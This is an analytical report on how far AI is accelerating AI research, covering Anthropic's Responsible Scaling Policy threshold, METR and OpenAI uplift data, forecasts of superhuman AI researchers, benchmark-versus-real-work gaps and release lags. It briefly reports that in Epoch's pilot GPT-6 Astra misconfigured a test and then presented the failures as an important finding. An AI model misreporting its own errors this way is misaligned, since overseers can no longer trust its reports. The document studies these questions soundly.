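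This account fits Epoch's public index, which rose at a steady pace from late 2024 until at least September 2026. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view that AI is keeping the pace high now, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising in a straight line, whereas an accelerating loop would bend it further upwards. AI could still be contributing if the line stays straight, because its growing help could be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

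### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The exact size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments and defines a threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

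In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

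By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argues that it already has. The public evidence suggests that progress is close to the threshold but does not settle whether the company has met it. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress. METR also compares the recent pace with the trend over 19 months, which may be slower than the fastest sustained rate that the policy uses.

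### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so research speed must more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, estimates the research speedup required.

The first step separates algorithmic progress from growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms normally supply a share s of that growth, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double it while training compute grows at its usual rate. If s is one half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, but Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

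The second step separates research labour L from experiment compute X:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^a · X^(1−a)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Cotra assumes the two inputs matter equally, so a is one half. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. An algorithmic speed-up of two to three times therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

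The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's tentative figure for today is about ten times, which means that each researcher in effect gets ten working days out of every day. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely achieves ten times as much as one person.

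The first assumption matters more than Cotra's range suggests, because estimates of normal algorithmic progress vary so much. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the annual efficiency gains from the previous section, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

| Normal efficiency gain per year | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour needed if experiment compute rises in step with labour |
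|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5.4 times | 29 times | 5.4 times |
| 3 times | 3.5 times | 12 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 7.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 60 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |

A 29-fold gain in labour is hard to believe, so anyone who accepts the lowest efficiency estimate has reason to doubt that AI labour alone caused the acceleration.

The last column drops the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become K times as productive has a strong incentive to give them K times the compute to test their extra ideas. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K, and two to three times the labour is enough. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

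Tadepalli uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI labour and 36 to the added compute. This split depends on Anthropic being able to add compute without its price rising steeply. AI is still the root cause of both parts, because it prompted the company to add the compute. But the 36 points will disappear if Anthropic can no longer find extra compute.

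Labour may also be a poorer substitute for compute than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes. Under that function, enough labour can produce any speed-up. But if research output follows the harmonic mean of labour (L) and compute (X), 2LX/(L + X), and the two start equal, even unlimited labour can only double output. The 2.5-fold to threefold speed-up in Cotra's calculation would then be impossible. Davidson concludes that the acceleration at Anthropic refutes such strong bottlenecks. That holds only if experiment compute did not also speed up, which Tadepalli disputes.

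### Direct evidence of uplift

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but such reports support the estimate only weakly. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

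In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase would imply an overall research uplift of more than twofold in every economic model Kwa tried, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

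In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did most of the rating behind this estimate. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For research to go ten times as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since AI helps with work that people lead, but the estimate doesn't measure how much that help speeds up their work.

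Trials are better evidence, but it has become difficult to compare people working with and without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, so the measured benefit is probably too small. METR therefore piloted a trial that compares people using two different models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further.

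Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart, so the speed-up supports the first link in Davidson's loop. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast as with no AI. But this was one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits current models best. This evidence makes an uplift of at least two times at Anthropic plausible, but the case for ten times still depends mainly on Cotra's assumptions and staff self-reports.

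### What could weaken the loop

The most immediate limit is compute. AI can propose far more experiments than a company can run, and AI agents also use compute. dprkay notes that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers had doubled their token use in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day, which leaves room for only a few more doublings. If some methods help mainly in larger training runs, as the previous section discussed, extra labour cannot replace growth in training compute.

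METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Tadepalli thinks the finding suggests that Anthropic can simply add compute for experiments, which it could no longer do once money or chips ran short. Davidson thinks the most plausible compute bottlenecks are ones that appear somewhat later, and the past year's results do not rule those out.

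Progress also slows more gradually as new ideas become harder to find. In the past, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more compute. To maintain the new pace, they also need AI's contribution to keep growing. The counterargument is that it does grow, because each generation of models is better at research than the last. Davidson now considers this first link much stronger than before. The third link also looks a little stronger, since reinforcement learning produced more progress than past returns on research effort suggested.

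Work that depends on human judgment may be harder to speed up. In the judgment tests that Kinniment and colleagues ran for METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers also lack a quick, automatic test of good research taste that they could use in reinforcement learning.

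Human review of code has already become a constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can't become more than ten times as fast.

Researchers can partly make up for models' weak judgment by trying many ideas. One staff member METR interviewed described trying ten at once to see which worked, an approach that requires a model to produce only some good ideas among many bad ones. But testing the bad ones takes compute, which worsens the first bottleneck. Anthropic's progress also sped up while models still had poor judgment, so that weakness has not prevented acceleration so far, though it could still prevent full automation.

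### Forecasts of automated AI research

Expectations have changed quickly. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that in under a decade, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects. Most of the later forecasts below come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

The group uses two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizon as a main reason for expecting this milestone sooner. The second, more demanding milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no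 AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts for this milestone five days after METR published its assessment. Futunn reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a forecast about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder by mid-2028 (median), previously late 2029 |
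| May 2026 | Jack Clark | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027, and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year |

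In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced a new method with their August forecast, which they prefer to extending the time-horizon trend. They assume that coding uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of two becomes three, then five, then nine, until it reaches the level of an automated coder. This avoids guessing what time horizon such a system would need, but makes the forecast depend on estimates of uplift, which are uncertain even for the present.

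The November forecasts agree partly because they draw on the same company's data. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended Anthropic's index of AI-led work. Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to put AI-driven progress five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. An extrapolation from under 1% to 26% is also weak evidence about the last part of the work, which is the hardest to automate. But progress has recently surprised people mostly by being faster than expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

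Everyone in Lifland's group assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Davidson thinks the loop could still fail to accelerate once AI does all the research, but even then expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

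## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Gains on tests carry over to real work, but agents perform at a much lower level there. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that AI agents at OpenAI finished without help doubled, but it was still below half. A month later, METR reported horizons of about a working week on its tests. How fast agents are improving at real work is harder to establish, because it depends on how reliable they have to be and which tasks people give them.

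### How a job differs from a test

The newsletter Understanding AI describes benchmark tasks as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Much real work is none of these. A benchmark's designers have already decided what counts as success, whereas an employee often has to find out what a manager or client wants. A program can score a benchmark answer in seconds, and models have had a lot of practice on tasks like this because reinforcement learning needs a score. People have to judge a report or a design, and they may disagree or take months to notice a fault.

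Benchmark tasks also require little background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, largely because the staff knew the project.

Employees also have colleagues, who answer questions and change the plan halfway through. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, so in Narayanan's view automating every task in a job would not automate the job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

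Some newer benchmarks include more of the difficulty of real work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, during which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%. Two firms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI agents only because one uses an older or cheaper model.

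### When people mark the work

Having people mark the same answers is the simplest way to see what automatic scoring misses. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a study of this kind using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and pass if the project's automated tests pass. In the study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and judged whether they would accept them.

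The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others were too poorly written to accept. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the rejection rate for AI changes was still about half. The agents were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as human contributors normally can. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower for the models of late 2026.

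A moderate drop in success rate corresponds to a large drop in time horizon, because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. On GPT-5's fitted curve, a fall in the success rate from 50% to 25% is equivalent to making the task about four times as long.

Epoch AI ran a broader test using its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of the job to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version that followed in October. According to *The Epoch Brief*, it covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

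Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to use.

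An AI that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier criteria first and a task is finished only when the work meets all of them. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all ten in about 60% of attempts, and at 99% it would do so in about 90%. Average scores can therefore rise for years before employees can hand over a single task, and then many tasks may quickly become automatable.

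Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing solved tasks is sensible, but it also holds down the average score, so measures of progress on such a test should count the removed tasks too.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again in November, including the two then at the top of Epoch's capability index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Fable 5.2 fell short despite its jump in the index, although it may have come closer than its predecessors.

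METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar divide between kinds of work. When progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November were meant to cover this weaker side. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The scoring task resembles one that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the move towards more creative evaluations was welcome and the poor results were unsurprising.

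These results show a weakness but give little evidence of whether it is shrinking. When no model has produced a useful evaluation, nobody can tell from the score whether the latest attempts were nearly good enough or far from it. Models went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it within six months, but a program can score that test.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can show whether AI helps people with their own work, even if AI can't finish that work alone. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

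*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares this slowdown with six years of exponential growth on METR's tests. The two findings are compatible because the best models in the trial had a time horizon of about an hour on tasks for newcomers, while the developers were experts working on large projects with high standards. The developers also spent time writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and checking or correcting its results.

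The trial's results are dated because its models are more than a year and a half old. METR started a follow-up in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The estimates now pointed to a speedup instead of a slowdown, and the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks they expected AI to speed up out of the study.

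Another problem, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. For example, a developer might need two hours for each of three tasks without agents, but three hours for each with agents working on all three at the same time. A trial that times each task separately would record a 50% slowdown, even though the developer has done six hours' work in three. METR has changed its study design and is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that the 2025 slowdown no longer holds, but it gives only a poor estimate of how large the gain has become.

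### What happens inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI can watch agents at work without running a trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed figures. An AI classifier read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the rates in either direction.

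A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures using a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated human time | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
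| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

The odds of success thus doubled about every four to five months. This is an average, and results differed widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Researchers who come to trust agents may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, which would exaggerate it. For example, if half an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were this kind of code, its success rate would be 52%. Raising monitoring's share to 70% would lift the rate to 63% without any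 improvement in the agent. The September report found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, so part of the gain may have come from this shift. The shift probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because raising the success rate from 23% to 46% this way would require monitoring to go from almost nothing to about two-fifths of all tasks.

The use of agents has grown much faster than their success. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. These figures measure use rather than results, and OpenAI says that the later increase can also reflect a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work.

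An agent that usually fails can still be worth using. If a task would take a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work take c hours, then trying the agent first saves

p · t − c

hours on average, assuming the person starts again after a failure. At 35% on a six-hour task, it pays as long as c is below about two hours. Cheap checking can therefore matter as much as a better model, which helps to explain why agents have spread fastest in programming.

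OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. A team willing to shrink to 60% of its size values its agents about as much as having two-thirds more people. The question was hypothetical, but the implied gain is much smaller than the gains in speed that some AI staff report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's judgment that "humans are still central to AI development".

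### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam uses these figures, together with data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR time horizon that usually goes with such a score, then divides that horizon by the one observed for the same model inside the company. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google when Naam instead uses the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario.

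A second comparison uses the estimated frontier on 1 September 2026, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 were calculated from the same internal figures, the horizon for matched models was about six and a half hours.

The 33-fold ratio sounds less extreme when converted back into success rates. According to the benchmark-based estimate, agents should finish about 80% of tasks lasting six and a half hours, whereas OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. That is a serious shortfall, but the ratio alone might wrongly suggest that agents were useless for anything longer than a few minutes.

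The larger ratios are also less reliable. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, then an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of almost four working weeks. METR's November results gave about one working week. Much of the gap between the ratios of 133 and 33 therefore probably comes from overestimating the benchmark horizon.

### Which objections succeed?

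One of the three objections Naam's essay addresses is that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure to convert into a horizon. This matters for the ratio of 133 but much less for the ratio of 33, because METR's own results lead to a figure close to 33. Using GPT-5's ratio again, a working week at 50% success corresponds to about seven hours at 80%, which is 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Anthropic's public lead over the companies that published data is far too small to explain the 33-fold gap. A gap that size is five doublings, or about 25 points on Epoch's index at five points per doubling. After Epoch changed its method, Fable 5.2 scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Naam had little Anthropic data to use, however, and criticises the company for making METR redact the most informative evidence from its assessment. Anthropic's agents could also be better suited to its own researchers' work than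 the index suggests.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR uses tasks that people have completed or that experts believe they could. Real requests include some that nobody could complete as given, because the idea is wrong, the data are missing or the researcher changes the plan. If a share u of requests is impossible, then

observed success rate = (1 − u) × success rate on possible tasks

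If u were 20%, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon would be meaningless.

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough estimate of how much impossible tasks matter. A logistic curve through the two success rates, with each placed at the midpoint of its band on a log scale, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, fairly close to Naam's 12. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon for the rest would be 44 minutes. If 30% were impossible, it would be 78 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to sevenfold. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

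METR's and OpenAI's figures may also differ because they count different people's hours. METR times people who are new to a project. It is unclear whether OpenAI's classifier estimates hours for such newcomers or for OpenAI's own researchers, who would need much less time for the same task. If it estimates hours for the researchers, the five-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, and together with impossible tasks it could explain nearly all of it.

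This would make the benchmark more accurate but no more useful to an employer, who wants to know how much of the existing staff's time an agent can save. Naam is therefore still right to warn that a 40-hour horizon on METR's chart does not mean an agent can take over a week of an experienced employee's work. However, the figure of 33 reflects both differences in ability and differences in how METR and the companies count tasks and hours.

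### Slower growth, or the same growth from a lower level?

If horizons were shorter on real work than on benchmarks by a constant factor, they would still double at the same rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In that case, the delay would be growing every month.

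The same curve-fitting, applied to both March and October, shows why the growth rate is hard to pin down.

| Success rate required | Horizon, March 2026 | Horizon, October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon at 25% success grew about as fast as METR's, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew. The agents became much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve also became flatter, as it would if something other than length caused many of the remaining failures. These estimates are crude because the 80% figures lie far below the two-hour minimum of the data and each curve is fitted to only two success rates.

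Impossible tasks could also produce this flattening. When agents fail most possible tasks, a few impossible ones make little difference, but as agents improve, the impossible ones make up more of the failures. If 20% of requests were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would have risen from 19 minutes to 44, a doubling time of about six months instead of 19 months. Naam's evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is widening.

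The required success rate also depends on the work. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Where a computer can easily check each attempt, the 25% row may be the most relevant. An agent that changes a hospital's records without supervision would need a success rate far above 80%, and the internal figures don't give a useful estimate of growth at that level.

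AI is clearly getting better at real work that people can specify and check. The OpenAI data fit exponential growth from a lower level at least as well as they fit a slowdown, but two months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't establish either. Nobody yet has a measure that could show a growth rate for work that depends mainly on judgment. Epoch's test comes closest to the evidence needed, provided that it keeps the same tasks and standards and continues to report the tasks that models have mastered.

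## How long does a research result take to reach a released model?

Outsiders can use a research result only once someone has released a model or product that contains it. For major AI methods, this release lag has ranged from seven months to more than four and a half years, and the known cases don't show that it is shrinking. Companies now release models much more often than in 2023, but that shortens the lag only by weeks. In 2026, safety concerns began to lengthen the lag for some of the most capable models.

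### Six cases

The table measures each lag from the first publication or public demonstration and shows it in brackets. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the release dates of Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.3.

| Result | Made public | First public product | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google Search with BERT, October 2019 (28 months) | GPT-1, June 2018 (12 months) |
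| Training from human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 (55 months) | Llama 2, July 2023 (73 months) |
| Training on successful reasoning | March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 (30 months) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (34 months) |
| Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 (7 months) | Moonlight, February 2025 (2 months) |
| Performance of OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | o3, April 2025 (4 months) | Kimi K2.5, by January 2026 (13 months) |
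| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with restrictions, June 2026 (2 months) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 (4 months) |

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The reasoning case starts with work by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who trained a model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. Muon is a more efficient rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The dates are for the first well-known examples, though small experimental models sometimes came earlier.

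Product lags fall from years to months down the table, but the table mixes methods with working models. o3 and Mythos Preview already worked when their developers first showed them, so most of the research was done before the measured lag began. Of the four methods, only Muon reached a product quickly. It was also the easiest to adopt, because a developer only has to replace one training rule with another in the software. Human feedback required people to make thousands of comparisons and a second model to predict their preferences. To show that research now reaches products sooner, we would need to know that training rules like Muon took much longer ten years ago.

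### The start date is a choice

The lag for training with human feedback depends on which publication you count from. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in June 2017, using it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI released InstructGPT 55 months later. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in September 2019, 28 months before InstructGPT. OpenAI described the version used for InstructGPT at about the time it launched the product, so counting from that description gives a lag of roughly zero.

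All three answers are defensible, but a comparison over time has to use the same rule throughout. People often switch rules without noticing, tracing an old technology back to its distant origins but a recent one only to the announcement that made the news. If we counted o3 from Zelikman's paper, its lag would be 37 months instead of four.

As companies publish less, the measured lag between research and release gets shorter, even if the work inside the companies takes just as long. OpenAI, for example, has never published a full account of how it trained o1, so anyone relying on its own documents would date the method and the product to the same day.

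### Slow cases are still unfinished

The other error comes from leaving out results that haven't reached a product yet. Suppose lags of two, six and ten years are always equally common, so the true average is six years. Someone who looks today at breakthroughs from five years ago will find that only those with two-year lags have reached a product.

| Age of the breakthroughs | Cases that have arrived | Their average lag | Share that arrived within three years |
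|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | Two-, six- and ten-year cases | 6 years | One third |
| 8 years | Two- and six-year cases | 4 years | One third |
| 5 years | Two-year cases only | 2 years | One third |

The average lag appears to fall from six years to two, although nothing has changed. The last column avoids this error because every group is measured over the same three years and unfinished cases stay in the total.

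Sorting cases by year of release instead of year of breakthrough doesn't solve the problem if research is growing. Suppose the number of breakthroughs doubles every two years, and equal shares of them take two, six and ten years to reach a release. The true average lag is six years. But because there are more recent breakthroughs than old ones, this year's releases come from the breakthroughs of two, six and ten years ago in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, and their average lag is 3.1 years.

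Slow results are easy to forget. In October 2017, four months after the transformer paper, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published capsule networks, a much-discussed design for recognising images. Nine years later, no widely used product depends on them. With capsule networks included, the three results from 2017 have lags of 28 months, 55 months and more than 109 months. The median is 55 months and will stay the same however long capsule networks take. Nobody can make the same calculation for 2024, because a result not yet in use could arrive next spring or take ten years.

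### More frequent releases

The table lists the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out smaller models and some updates. Most of the dates up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) dates that model's release to 3 September, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates its successor's to 17 November.

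| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), updated 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November) |
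| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |

Between March 2023 and February 2025, the average interval was about 180 days at OpenAI and 120 at Anthropic. Since then it has been about 80 days at OpenAI and 70 at Anthropic.

A research result can take years to reach a released model even when releases are frequent. In the 30 months between Zelikman's paper and o1-preview, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, none of which was a reasoning model. More frequent releases shorten only the time a finished improvement waits for the next launch, which on average is half the interval between releases. That wait has fallen by about 50 days at OpenAI and 25 at Anthropic, which is little compared with a lag of 30 months.

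Releases also differ in how much they improve on their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 three months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, but the larger change was in price. Rojas reports that it achieved this result at less than a third of the cost.

Competition probably explains part of the faster schedule. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much longer than three months. A company that holds back a finished model for six months can now expect rivals to overtake it.

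### Safety testing and limited releases

Developers also have reasons to delay releasing a trained model. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and launched it seven months later, after testing it for dangerous behaviour and training it further.

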